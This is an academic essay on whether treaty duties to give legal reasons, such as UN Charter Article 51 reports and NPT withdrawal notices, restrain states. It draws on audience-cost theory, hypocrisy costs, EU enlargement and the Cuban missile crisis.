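# Does a duty to give legal reasons restrain states, or only dress up their decisions?

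## What a duty to justify requires, and what it would mean for it to restrain

The United Nations Charter forbids its members to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. A state acting in self-defence does not need permission first, but under Article 51 whatever it does "shall be immediately reported to the Security Council".

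The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contains a similar bargain about withdrawal. Under Article X.1 a party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party itself makes that decision, but in return it must give every other party and the Security Council three months' notice, including "a statement of the extraordinary events" it has in mind. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Council for breaching its inspection duties under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By November a senior Iranian official was suggesting that Iran might withdraw if hostilities resumed, as the Russian state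 outlet Sputnik reported in *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

A self-judging determination is a finding that a treaty leaves to the state concerned. Article X.1 pairs this with a duty to justify, a treaty obligation to state reasons, usually legal ones, for an act or a finding. The combination appeals to negotiators because it lets a state keep the decision while giving other states something in exchange. It already appears in proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence, such as the one by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Scholars disagree about how much the other states get, and Keitner (2018), in *Explaining International Acts*, quotes both camps. Abram Chayes, once the US State Department's chief lawyer, thought the need to justify was "an important substantive check on the legality of action". The law professors Jack Goldsmith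 and Eric Posner think that governments often use legal language "to mask or rationalize" what they do out of self-interest.

### Notice, consultation, reasons, review

Four obligations are easily confused. A state gives notice when it tells others that it has acted or is about to. It consults when it talks to them while it can still change its plans. It gives reasons when it explains why it has acted or plans to act. It submits to review when a reviewer (a court, panel or council) has the right to judge whether those reasons are good enough.

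The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Safeguards* has all four. Safeguards are temporary barriers against a surge of imports. A government may impose one only after an investigation, and the investigating authorities must publish their "findings and reasoned conclusions reached on all pertinent issues of fact and law". Article 12 separately covers notification and consultation, and Article 14 covers dispute settlement.

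Article 51 requires much less. Green (2015), in *The Article 51 Reporting Requirement for Self-Defense Actions*, concludes that on a strict reading it requires only notice. The English word "reported" suggests a document with some content, but the equally authentic French text requires only that states bring their measures to the Council's attention. The drafting history supports the same reading. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals of 1944, an early blueprint for the UN, would have kept the Council "fully informed" of what regional alliances were doing or planning, and that wording survived well into the San Francisco conference of 1945 before the delegates replaced it. Some lawyers have since argued that a report must contain evidence of the attack, or at least some account of the planned response. Green answers that the adopted text requires neither, and he is surely right about the text.

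Still, even the barest Article 51 letter (the report a state sends to the Security Council) contains one legal reason. A government that writes "we are acting in self-defence" has named the rule it relies on and implied that an armed attack took place, a claim that other states can check. So Article 51 is better described as a very weak duty to justify than as no duty at all. States seldom complied with it during the Cold War but do so more often now.

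Article X.1 of the NPT requires notice and reasons but no consultation, and it names no reviewer. A withdrawing state need not make a legal argument. It must describe the events that "it regards" as a danger, so even its explanation rests on its own judgement. The only outside standard is that the events must relate to the subject of the treaty. Without a reviewer, a dispute over whether a withdrawal was proper can last for decades. According to Finke, the UN does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

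A state can owe reasons even for a decision that is entirely its own, as a dispute between Djibouti and France shows. Djibouti had asked France for a judicial file by letter rogatory, a formal request for legal help from abroad. According to a digest by the human rights institute IHRDA, a 1986 convention between the two countries allowed France to refuse if it "considered" that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. Another article of the convention required reasons for a refusal. In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (2008), the International Court of Justice found that France had broken this requirement by never giving Djibouti its reasons. The Court rejected all of Djibouti's other requests, including its request for the file.

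The Court examined a French judge's grounds for withholding the file, but not closely. Keith, a member of the Court, pointed out in *Declaration of Judge Keith* that it only quoted six sentences from her reasons. Those sentences seemed to concern only some declassified defence documents in the file, and didn't address the other pending case she had also relied on. As for the remedy, the Court held that its finding of a violation was sufficient satisfaction. A court can therefore enforce a duty to give reasons separately from the underlying decision, but here the enforcement placed very little burden on France.

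### Advice beforehand and justification afterwards

Keitner distinguishes the legal advice that government lawyers give ministers before a decision from the explanation that the government gives other states and the public afterwards. The advice usually stays secret so that it can be frank. A duty to justify applies directly only to the public explanation. It might also affect the advice, if ministers who know they will have to publish reasons start asking for them earlier, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

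Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows how far a government's public statements about the law can differ from the legal advice it receives. In mid-January the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, told the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, that military action would need a further Security Council resolution. That same month Blair told the House of Commons that in some circumstances a UN resolution was not necessary. By 7 March Goldsmith had written that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one. The military and the civil service both asked for something clearer, and he then advised that on the "better view" the invasion had a secure legal basis. When Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry later asked Blair about the mismatch between his January statement and the advice he was getting, he replied that he had been speaking "not in a sense as a lawyer, but politically".

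Blair's speeches alone would have given a poor idea of the legal advice. Equally, a thick file of legal memoranda does not prove that the published reasons constrained anyone.

### What "restrain" and "rationalize" can mean

People who think public reasons restrain governments usually have in mind an audience cost or a hypocrisy cost. An audience cost is the loss a government suffers when people who heard its public commitment see it break that commitment. A hypocrisy cost is the loss it suffers when people see its conduct contradict principles it professes, whether or not it promised anything. Suppose a government writes to the Security Council that it will bomb targets across the border only until the rocket fire stops. If the rockets stop and the bombing continues, it risks an audience cost. If it has spent ten years condemning a neighbour for the same sort of bombing, it risks a hypocrisy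 cost from the first day of bombing.

Sceptics reply that such a letter is cheap talk, meaning that the government loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false, and does not commit itself to anything. On that view, the government would have sent the same letter whatever it meant to do.

"Restrain" could mean four different things here. A state might drop an act because it can find no reason it is willing to give publicly. It might go ahead in a milder form that fits the reason it can give. It might stop sooner, because the reason no longer applies. Or it might do exactly what it planned but find the next act harder, because it has committed itself to a principle that does not cover that act. These effects are very different, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

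A duty to justify could restrain a state by making its action milder or by making it stop sooner. In August 2013 the British government published its legal position on striking Syria over chemical weapons, and one of its conditions was that any force be "strictly limited in time and scope". Publishing that condition gave critics a standard by which to judge a strike, but it is much harder to know whether the government would have planned a bigger one without it. Article 51 allows self-defence only until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace, so a state that invokes it relies on a justification that can lapse. But governments can argue about when it lapses. During the Falklands war of 1982, as Green recounts, Britain told the Council that only measures which were "actually effective" would count.

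Government lawyers believe that the reasons they give today affect what happens later. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Council's authorization, the United States offered policy reasons and avoided announcing a new legal doctrine. Its acting legal adviser, Michael Matheson, explained that the allies did not want their justification to weaken existing limits on force. This caution had mixed success. Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo in 2014 to justify annexing Crimea, although many observers rejected the comparison.

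"Rationalize" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the reasons have no effect, because the government decides first, then has a justification written, and would have acted the same way without it. Or it can mean that the reasons make the act easier, because a respectable legal argument reassures doubtful ministers, officers and allies. The difference matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because a duty to give reasons is merely useless in the first case but harmful in the second.

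Iraq fits the licence reading well. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a Foreign Office lawyer who left her post over the war, said that the government seemed to treat international law "simply as an impediment to be removed". But the lawyer Dapo Akande, whom Keitner cites, found that all the main players thought it essential for the Attorney General to be able to call the war lawful, and that none of them thought it right to fight if he could not. That gave Goldsmith something close to a veto, at least in principle. Keitner concludes that international law both constrains leaders and emboldens them. That may be right, but the claim that it constrains them depends on what Blair would have done if Goldsmith had kept to his January view, which nobody knows.

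### Why the evidence is hard to get

The Iraq war left a written record. When ministers abandon an operation because their lawyers can find no presentable reason for it, they leave at most a confidential memo, and no public inquiry follows. Article 51 letters don't capture these cases, because they come from states that went ahead or were publicly reserving the right to.

A hypothetical example shows how badly the Council's archive can mislead about whether the duty to report restrains governments. Suppose governments are tempted to use force 100 times, and in 40 of those cases they have no reason they could decently publish. The duty stops 30 of the 40. If governments report all the remaining cases, the Council receives 70 letters, ten of them feeble. Now suppose governments are tempted only 70 times, ten of them without a decent reason, and the duty stops nobody. The Council again receives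 70 letters, ten of them feeble, even though the duty prevented 30 uses of force in the first case and none in the second.

Green faced a practical version of this problem, because no major dataset on armed conflict records the parties' legal claims. To estimate the number of self-defence claims, he took a Swedish dataset of conflicts, removed the purely internal ones and those the Council had authorized, treated the rest as self-defence claims, and checked a tenth of them by hand. This is a sensible way to work out how often states that fight also report, but the data leave out states that considered fighting but decided against it.

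Judge Stephen Schwebel, dissenting in the International Court's 1986 *Nicaragua* case, observed that a state cannot act covertly and also officially report the action. A duty to report may therefore push some operations into secrecy, and outsiders may be unable to tell these from operations that ministers called off.

A further difficulty is that governments often explain themselves when no treaty requires it. As Keitner sets out, a state whose conduct is hard to reconcile with the law can offer a legal rationale, offer a policy rationale, or stay silent. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets together after reports of chemical attacks. They did not claim self-defence, so the reporting duty in Article 51 did not apply. Britain published a legal case for humanitarian intervention anyway. France said its action conformed to the "goals and values" of the Charter,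 and the American ambassador called the strikes "justified, legitimate, and proportionate" without offering a legal theory. A year earlier, after a similar strike of its own, the United States had published no legal justification, and a senator and an advocacy group were still pressing for one ten months later.

So showing that a state gave reasons, or even that giving them left it worse off, proves little. The question is what the duty adds to the explanations governments would have given anyway. It could require a state to speak, and fix when and to whom. It could also make silence count as evidence. In *Nicaragua*, the Court counted the United States' failure to report against its claim of collective self-defence, though it did not treat the failure as decisive.

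Law professors disagree about whether it is better to make a silent government give legal reasons. Jack Goldsmith, despite his scepticism, wrote of the British paper of 2013 that a poor legal justification is always better than none, because silence can look like indifference to law. Monica Hakimi gave the opposite advice after the American strike of 2017. She argued that any legal justification would be "novel and a stretch" and would risk enabling later uses of force, so a bland statement of support for the rules was safer. If she is right, a duty to justify will sometimes make a government set a bad precedent that it would otherwise have avoided by staying silent.

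## The case for restraint: public reasons expose a government to costs

Hakimi's worry about bad precedents makes sense only if the reasons a government publishes have consequences later. Scholars who think such reasons restrain governments have proposed several ways outsiders could penalize a government for them. The most precise account comes from research on military threats, not legal reasons.

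### Audience costs

Each government in a crisis wants the other to believe it will fight. Each would say so whether or not it meant it, so a private warning is weak evidence of its intentions. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, the political scientist James Fearon (1994) argued that a public threat is more credible because domestic audiences punish a leader who makes one and then backs down.

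In *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, the economist Selçuk Özyurt (2014) sets out a version of a model that treats a crisis as a war of attrition. Two states want the same prize, such as a strip of territory, which is worth v to each. At every moment, each can escalate, attack or back down. If either attacks, each bears the cost of war, w. If one backs down, the other takes the prize, and the state that backed down incurs an audience cost of c × t, where t is how long the confrontation has lasted. The rate c is higher for a leader with a harsher audience.

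A leader therefore loses nothing by backing down at the start, but would lose more with each day of confrontation. After t = w/c, the loss from backing down, c × t, exceeds the loss from war, w, and the leader would rather fight than give in. Suppose governments A and B would each lose 12 in a war, and that backing down would lose A 3 for each day of confrontation and B only 2. After day four, A prefers war to backing down. On that day B would lose 8 by giving in and 12 by fighting, so it would give in. But B can foresee this at the start, when it would lose nothing by giving in, so it gives in then.

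In Fearon's model, neither government knows how much the other would suffer in a war, but each can learn from the other's escalation. Governments that dread war tend to back down early, so one that keeps escalating is probably not bluffing. If both reach the point where backing down would be worse than war before either has learned enough, they fight. Fearon concluded that the visible military balance has no direct effect on who wins once the crisis is under way, because both sides took it into account before it started. The advantage goes to the government whose domestic audience would punish backing down more harshly, and he expected this to favor democracies.

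Fearon assumed audience costs and worked out their consequences. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2012) points out in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* that the model does not explain why voters would punish a leader for backing down, and that theorists have had trouble explaining it. Fearon called the link to democracy a plausible working hypothesis.

A government that states a legal reason, like one that makes a public threat, tells an audience what to expect. If it promises to bomb only until the rocket fire stops, and continuing after that hurts it more than an unpopular war ordinarily would, it is in the same position as Fearon's leader.

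The analogy is weaker here because Fearon's audience is mostly domestic and follows a crisis on the front pages, whereas few voters have ever read a letter to the Security Council. Even in a crisis, Gartzke and Lupu argue in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, the public may know too little about foreign policy to do what the theory requires. Diplomats, lawyers, journalists and opposition politicians are more likely than voters to notice a broken legal justification, and voters will hear of it only if one of them objects publicly.

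The other difficulty, which seems to me more serious for anyone drafting a treaty, is that audience costs hold a leader to whatever he said. In Fearon's model, they can lock two governments into a war over stakes that neither would have fought for at the outset. If a government's letter promises to stop when the rockets stop, audience costs give it a reason to stop then, but they give it a reason to carry on if the letter promises to fight until the militia no longer exists. So audience costs restrain a government only if something else, such as the law it has to cite, has already pushed it towards a modest reason.

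### Leaders who avoid being pinned down

Historians and political scientists have looked for audience costs in real crises and found little evidence of them. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) selected the crises since 1945 that should have been most likely to support the theory.

Their clearest case is Suez. In October 1956 Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel twelve hours to pull back from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let them station troops along it. Egypt refused. The British and French bombed its airfields, landed a small force at the northern end of the canal, and then withdrew when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars. If voters punish empty threats, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, should have lost support. Yet just after the ceasefire 53% of British respondents agreed with his handling of the crisis, and his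 party increased its majority at the next election. Most people were glad that he had dropped a policy they never liked. When pollsters had asked in September about giving Egypt an ultimatum, 49% were against it and 34% in favour.

Snyder and Borghard note that critics did attack Eden for lying to Parliament about his collusion with Israel over Suez. France had secretly invited the Israelis to invade, to give Britain and France a pretext for stepping in. So critics who cared little about an unfulfilled threat did care about a false justification. The political damage was modest, since Eden's party didn't lose the election over it and Snyder and Borghard attribute his resignation to ill health. But this part of the episode concerns stated reasons, and it favours the restraint view.

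Snyder and Borghard give several reasons why audience costs are rare. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches an earlier speech. During the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81, Americans turned against President Jimmy Carter because they wanted tougher action, and a search of American newspapers found no direct complaint that he had failed to carry out his threats. Voters also care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Foreign dictators seldom seem to follow the threatening country's politics closely enough for audience costs to influence them. Leaders also hardly ever commit themselves clearly. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in *Conflict among Nations* (1977), searched twentieth-century crises for a threat that committed a previously uncommitted government and found none; leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences".

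On 4 September 1962, John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. Six weeks later he knew that it had, and he told his advisers ruefully that he should have said "that we don't care". His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that Kennedy had promised action but not an invasion, so a blockade and more surveillance would be enough to keep his word. Kennedy plainly felt constrained by his earlier statement, though its vagueness let him choose how to respond.

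The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), which examined great-power crises from 1875 to 1962. He argued that democratic leaders avoid commitments that would limit their options, and that their opponents take little notice when they do make them. The teaching notes *Audience costs (Week 7)* list the crises with extracts.

Slantchev replied that these two findings are hard to reconcile, because leaders would have little reason to go to such trouble to avoid public commitments that don't bind anyone. He also found evidence for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco, and his government then suffered heavy political damage at home for accepting what Germans saw as a humiliation.

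This reply is good, but it proves less than Slantchev would like. Leaders have other reasons to be vague. Slantchev himself says that a clear threat can provoke the opponent or bring in third parties. In *Going Private*, Matthew Baum (2004) adds that public scrutiny makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, so American presidents tend to keep a crisis quiet when the stakes are modest and they aren't sure of winning.

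Özyurt found a mathematical reason for a leader not to want a harsh audience. In his version of the game, each government thinks the other has a probability z of being stubborn, meaning that it will never back down. Everyone expects a leader with a mild audience to give up early, so each day he holds out is stronger evidence that he is stubborn. The leader with the milder audience does better if z/(1−z) is greater than v/w, where v is the value of the prize and w is the loss from war. If the prize is worth a quarter of that loss, z must be above 20%.

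The archives can't settle the matter either. Gartzke and Lupu observe that a leader who deliberately exposes himself to his voters' anger has every reason not to write this down, since voters who learned of the plan might not cooperate. And when the mechanism works perfectly, voters punish no one. In the numerical example above, B gives in on the first day, so A's voters never have a retreat to punish. Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, report that some researchers have called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. That is a fair defence of the theory against a thin record, but it would also be available if the theory were false.

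A smaller claim than Fearon's survives, which is that leaders behave as though clear public commitments might hurt them and protect themselves by staying vague. Leaders choose how vague to make their threats, but the parties to a treaty can limit how vague a justification may be. They could require a government to name the facts it relies on, the rule it invokes and the condition on which it will stop. This would make McNamara's way out much harder to take. If Snyder and Borghard are right that vagueness is one of the main reasons audience costs are so rare, a duty to be specific would remove that reason.

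A specific statement of reasons would not remove the other obstacles to punishing a government. Voters who approve of the bombing won't punish a government because the bombing went on longer than its letter justified. A government can also still make what Snyder and Borghard call an appeal to changed circumstances. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet fighter aircraft it had warned about were not on their way, and hardly anyone would want to punish that. So specificity should matter most with an audience that already doubts the act, or one whose own interests depend on governments keeping their word, as those of other governments often do.

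### Hypocrisy costs

In *Weapons of Mass Migration*, the political scientist Kelly Greenhill studied governments that create or threaten a mass movement of refugees to extract something from a richer neighbour. She found that these governments were often helped by hypocrisy costs, which arise from a real or perceived gap between the target state's principles and its conduct. A democracy that has praised the right of asylum for decades can still turn the boats back, but it must do so under the scrutiny of its own human rights groups. Greenhill counts the European Union's decision in the mid-2000s to lift the rest of its arms embargo on Libya among the results of such pressure.

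Greenhill's cases also show that thugs can exploit hypocrisy costs, because anyone who can draw attention to the gap between a government's words and its conduct can use that gap against it.

Martha Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asked why even a state with no military rival often fails to get its way. She argued that the structure of world politics is social as well as material. A dominant state can't coerce everyone all the time, so it needs others to accept its leadership as legitimate, and they do this partly because of the principles it professes.

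Finnemore developed the point in an article with Henry Farrell, reproduced in Farrell's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013). The American-led order rests on liberal principles that the United States has to keep affirming but can't consistently follow. For instance, it opposed the spread of nuclear weapons but tacitly accepted Israel's and signed a civil nuclear deal with India. Other states mostly said nothing publicly. Allies benefited from the order and feared retaliation, so they complained in private, while China's and Russia's own records made them unconvincing critics.

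On this account, hypocrisy normally does a government little harm, because the people who could penalize it look away. Farrell and Finnemore thought that the leaks of American secrets by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had changed this. Experts already assumed that the United States was hacking Chinese computers, but once official documents confirmed it, Chinese officials could hardly stay silent without looking weak. Farrell and Finnemore wrote that Washington had been forced to stop shaming China for hacking. They expected Washington to persuade nobody that spying for security was different from stealing commercial secrets.

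That prediction held up poorly. In May 2014, seven months after the article appeared online, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement relied on the distinction between commercial theft and other spying, which the article had expected to fail. The United States was embarrassed, but it needed only an exception claim (the argument that a rule is valid but doesn't cover the case at hand) to get past the embarrassment.

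Farrell and Finnemore's observation about documents is still useful, because a government incurs a hypocrisy cost only if there is a record of both its principle and its conduct. A duty to justify produces a signed and dated record of the principle, but somebody else has to find out what the government did. A government can avoid hypocrisy by professing only its own interests. Farrell and Finnemore call this the easiest course for Washington, though they think it would wreck the order that Washington leads. A state that must give a legal reason can't openly take this course, because it has to endorse a principle that applies to others too.

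### Reasons that fit too well

In *Strategic Uses of Argument* (1995), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster considered how much it matters that the principle has to be general if the government doesn't believe in it. He drew on the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789. Many delegates were there to protect property, or their own state or class. They could rarely say so in debate, so they argued from justice or the common good. Elster thought two constraints would affect them even if they were all insincere.

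One cost of giving public reasons is having to apply them consistently. Suppose a landowner argues that only people who own land should vote, because they have a lasting stake in the country. Someone then points out that tenants on ninety-year leases also have a lasting stake. The landowner can accept them as voters or give a reason to exclude them, but if he drops his principle instead, everyone will see that he adopted it because it suited him.

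Elster also described an imperfection constraint. If a principle matches the speaker's interest in every detail, listeners assume it is a disguise for that interest. If a landowner proposes giving the vote to exactly those people who already support him, nobody will believe he is acting on principle, however he words it. To be believed, he has to propose something a bit broader, which means conceding something. Elster called the overall effect "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

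A government that wants to bomb an armed group across its border would like a principle that permits this raid but nothing its rivals might ever want to do. No such principle would sound like law, so the government argues that a state may strike an armed group when the host country is unable or unwilling to stop it. Its rivals can then invoke the same principle.

The constraint is looser than this suggests. Elster recognized that there are many respectable principles to choose from, and a government with good lawyers can usually find one that fits its interests closely, but not so closely that it looks suspicious. Publicity can also make it harder to change position. James Madison, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, recalled that meeting behind closed doors allowed delegates to change their minds, whereas if they had committed themselves in public, they would have felt obliged to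 stay consistent. Similarly, a government that has to publish its reasons early in a crisis may find it harder to admit later that they were wrong.

### Entrapment

The eastward enlargement of the European Union is the best-known case of a group of states apparently giving way to its own principles. Frank Schimmelfennig described it in *The Community Trap* (2001).

After the communist governments of eastern Europe fell in 1989, their successors wanted to join the European Community. Most members had good reasons to refuse. The applicants were poor and had many farmers, so admitting them would send farming and regional aid money east. They also had almost no bargaining power, since they needed the Community's market far more than it needed theirs. A student of bargaining would have expected the Community to offer trade without membership, and in 1991 it signed agreements of that kind with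 Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. That year the French president, François Mitterrand, suggested that membership might be decades away.

Yet in June 1993 the members promised that the associated countries could join once they met certain conditions. In December 1997 they agreed to open talks with five of them, and eight eastern European countries joined in 2004. Any member could have vetoed the enlargement, but none did.

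Schimmelfennig's explanation starts with what the Community had been saying since the 1950s. The preamble to its 1957 founding treaty called on the other peoples of Europe who shared its ideals to join. During the Cold War this invitation had no practical consequences, because Moscow would never have let Poland accept. After 1989 the applicants took it up. They and their supporters inside the Community, above all Germany and Britain, asked how a union of European democracies could turn away European democracies. The reluctant governments raised practical difficulties and played for time, but they couldn't reject the principle without disowning what they had always said the Community was for. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. Opponents hold a speaker to a principle he once invoked for advantage, and he can't drop it without looking inconsistent. This works without changing anyone's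 mind, so the reluctant members could vote for enlargement while still disliking it.

Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova disputed this in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (2003). They argued that ordinary self-interest could explain enlargement, because it cost the old members little and brought them markets and a stable neighbourhood. The terms of entry partly support them. Farmers in the new member states began with a quarter of the direct payments that western farmers received, and the old members could keep eastern workers out for up to seven years. If entrapment did help the eastern states get in, bargaining power decided the terms. I think Schimmelfennig still has the better account of the early 1990s, when the reluctant governments expected large costs but accepted enlargement in principle anyway.

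This was a favourable setting for holding governments to their stated principles, however. The Community had repeated its principle for more than thirty years and built its identity on it, and the applicants had allies among the member states. A government that sends the Security Council a single letter about a single raid has a much shorter record of statements to stay consistent with.

Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson, in *Twisting Tongues and Twisting Arms* (2007), tried to explain more generally how an argument can compel an opponent to yield. They wanted a model that left out private beliefs, because observers can't know what politicians privately believe. In their model, one side tells an audience what the issue is about and what should therefore be done. The opponent can dispute the description, or accept it and deny that the conclusion follows. If the audience would tolerate neither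 reply, the opponent has to yield, even if unpersuaded.

One example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men the state conscripts. Druze leaders argued that citizens who bear the same burden as Jews deserve the same rights. Israeli politicians had long treated military service as the mark of a good citizen, so they found this argument hard to answer. Most Muslim and Christian Arabs in Israel did not serve and could not make the same argument.

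A duty to justify helps the opponents in such a contest because it gives them a fixed text to argue from. It helps them less if the government can reply that its principle is sound but this case is an exception. On Krebs and Jackson's account, whether that reply succeeds depends on the audience, and some audiences will accept a very slight distinction.

### Arguing law in front of other states

Ian Johnstone, a scholar of international law who has also worked at the UN, argued in *Security Council Deliberations* (2003) that governments speaking in the Council address a demanding legal audience as well as their friends and enemies. Diplomats, legal advisers, UN officials and academic lawyers form what he calls an interpretive community. They disagree about a great deal, but they share a sense of what counts as a legal argument, and a state's need for an oilfield doesn't count. A government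 has to cite a rule, show that the facts fit it and explain why the same rule wouldn't permit something everyone rejects. It will also have to face the same people later on other subjects, when it may need them to believe it.

Johnstone claimed that legal debate rules some positions out and makes others harder to defend. He did not claim that the better argument wins. Permanent members of the Council have vetoes, and diplomats vote on instructions from home. Elster's consistency constraint lasts longer in this setting, because a foreign ministry's legal department keeps records of past statements that voters may forget.

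Whether such an audience can tell a good reason from a bad one also depends on how clear the rule is. Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, asked in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) why strong states obey rules that nobody can enforce against them. Part of his answer was determinacy, by which he meant how clearly a rule tells a state what it may and may not do. Other states can recognize a breach of a clear rule and see through excuses for it, but a government can break a vague rule and sincerely deny having done so. Very simple rules, however, produce absurd results in unusual cases. Franck thought a more flexible rule could work if everyone accepted some body's authority to decide what it means in a given case.

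An explanation can be tested only if it is detailed enough and the standard it must meet is clear enough. However fully a state explains its withdrawal from the NPT, hardly any explanation could be shown to fall short of a standard like "supreme interests". Under Article 51, "armed attack" is a fairly clear standard by comparison, but the letter reporting self-defence may be too short for anyone to test against it.

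## The case for restraint: having to write the reasons changes the decision

A government may act differently because it knows it will have to write a letter giving its legal reasons. This may be true even if the letter is too short for other states to test those reasons, and they can hardly punish the government for it. Many who make this argument have been government lawyers.

Suppose a minister wants to stop weapons reaching an armed group across the border, and expects to have to defend her decision in legal terms. She calls in a lawyer while she still has several options. The lawyer can find a respectable argument for attacking a convoy near the border but none for bombing the airport where the weapons land, so she orders the raid on the convoy. Other governments read an unremarkable letter about the raid and never learn that bombing the airport was an option.

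Having to write the reasons can restrain the minister even if nobody punishes her, which is an advantage because voters rarely seem to punish anyone. But it only works if she consults the lawyer before she has made up her mind.

### Cuba, October 1962

Abram Chayes was the State Department's Legal Adviser during the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1974 he published a short book, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He argued that law had restrained the American government, given it a way to justify itself and supplied an organization through which it could act. He discussed the same points in an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*.

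On 16 October President Kennedy's advisers began discussing what to do about Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The main options were a naval blockade and an air strike, perhaps followed by an invasion. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), sixteen missiles were operational by 20 October. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that this was the last chance to destroy them before the Soviets hid them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the Chiefs' plan for 800 sorties would kill several thousand Russians and still miss at least a third of the missiles. He wanted a blockade and then negotiations.

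Both options involved force, since even a blockade meant stopping other countries' ships. The Soviet Union would veto any request for Security Council permission. The obvious alternative was to claim self-defence, but that required an armed attack. If missiles in Cuba counted as one, Chayes asked, what about the American missiles in Turkey and Italy? He also wrote in his book that a self-defence claim would have implied that "national discretion not international law" governed the situation (quoted by the historian Jonathan Colman in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, 2019).

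The lawyers turned instead to the Organization of American States (OAS). Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, its members could, by a two-thirds vote, recommend measures, including armed force, against a threat to the peace of the continent, even if nobody had yet attacked. The UN Charter leaves some room for regional bodies like the OAS to deal with such threats. This argument suited a blockade much better than a bombing raid, because asking Latin American governments to approve a surprise attack would have given it away. Chayes therefore thought the advice to go to the OAS first was "tantamount to saying" that the president couldn't bomb or invade, at least to begin with.

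An unsigned Office of Legal Counsel memo of 19 October 1962, *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba*, made a similar distinction. It suggested that if there was no time to wait for the OAS, the United States could act on the organization's behalf and ask it to ratify the action afterwards. This was defensible for a blockade, which the navy could lift if the members refused, but would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba.

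Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it two days later. Officials called it a "quarantine" to avoid suggesting a state of war, and applied it only to offensive weapons. On 23 October the OAS backed it unanimously within about six hours. Chayes took the resolution to the White House, where a secretary retyped the president's proclamation to include it before he signed. By 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had agreed to withdraw the missiles.

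### Whether the lawyers chose the blockade

Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy during the crisis, had wanted an air strike. In April 1963 he and Chayes both spoke about the quarantine at a meeting of the American Society of International Law. Acheson said the propriety of the quarantine was not a legal issue, because another state had challenged the power, position and prestige of the United States, and "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". On this view, a president may find a legal argument useful but would be foolish to choose a policy for its sake.

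Acheson had argued differently during the crisis. Chayes's deputy, Leonard Meeker, kept notes of the advisers' meeting on 19 October, available as Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Nicholas Katzenbach of the Justice Department said there that self-defence could justify American action. Acheson agreed that self-defence was entirely sufficient and rejected any need for OAS approval. Their reading of the Charter would have covered an air strike as well as a blockade. Only Meeker's narrower reading counted against the air strike, and the advisers could choose between the two readings.

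The order of events also counts against a strong version of Chayes's story. The lawyers spoke on the morning of 19 October, but one participant thought a meeting with the president the night before had already tentatively settled on a blockade. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, then reopened the question and argued for an air strike. When McNamara listed the advantages of a blockade the next day, he mentioned allies, American tradition, leadership of the free world and the risk of general war, but not the law. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, disliked a surprise attack because it would recall Pearl Harbor. He answered "That's all political; it's not legal" when Meeker told him a blockade would be legal if the OAS approved it.

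Some of the legal reasoning changed to fit the policy. In September, Colman reports, Chayes wrote that an OAS blockade could count as "enforcement action", which needs the Security Council's authorization, and that the Soviet veto made such authorization impossible. In October Meeker told the advisers that they could make "a reasonably good argument to the contrary". The president told congressional leaders on 22 October that he would go ahead without the OAS even if that made the blockade illegal. According to Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), Quincy Wright was among the lawyers who thought it was illegal anyway.

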